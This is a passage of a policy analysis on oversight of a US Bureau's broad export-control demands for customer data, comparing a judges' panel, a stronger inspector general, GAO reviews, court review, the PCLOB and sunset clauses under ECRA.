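The panel of judges and the stronger IG complement each other. The judges can stop a broad demand but depend on what the Bureau tells them, while the IG can read the Bureau's records, hear complaints and tell the judges if officials are breaking the approved rules. Together they would cover the first two cases, although neither could make the Johor operator take the laboratory back.

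This pair would still be weak if the President dismissed the IG or if the Treasury held the important records. Having GAO do some of the yearly reviews would cover much of that gap. Giving GAO and the committees written reasons for overruling staff advice would also give Congress a better chance of learning about the third case in time.

Fuller court review works best when someone can tell customers they have a case. An IG who finds a wrong entry could notify the customer, who could then sue if the Bureau refused to correct it. Court review would also help companies on the Entity List, whose problems the panel of judges would not handle.

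Adding the extended PCLOB to the stronger IG would bring in privacy expertise and wider access to other departments. But both can only make recommendations, so the Bureau could ignore them as easily as it could ignore the IG alone.

Congress could also give itself more influence by making some powers temporary. Earlier export-control laws expired unless Congress renewed them, but ECRA has no expiration date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains. If the power to make broad demands for customer data lapsed every four years, the Bureau would have to show what it had done with the records to keep that power. Congress used the 2024 renewal of Section 702, for example, to require audits of the FBI's searches. Congress can also fail to agree before a deadline, as it did for Section 702 in June 2026, so the law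 should state what happens to the records if the power lapses.
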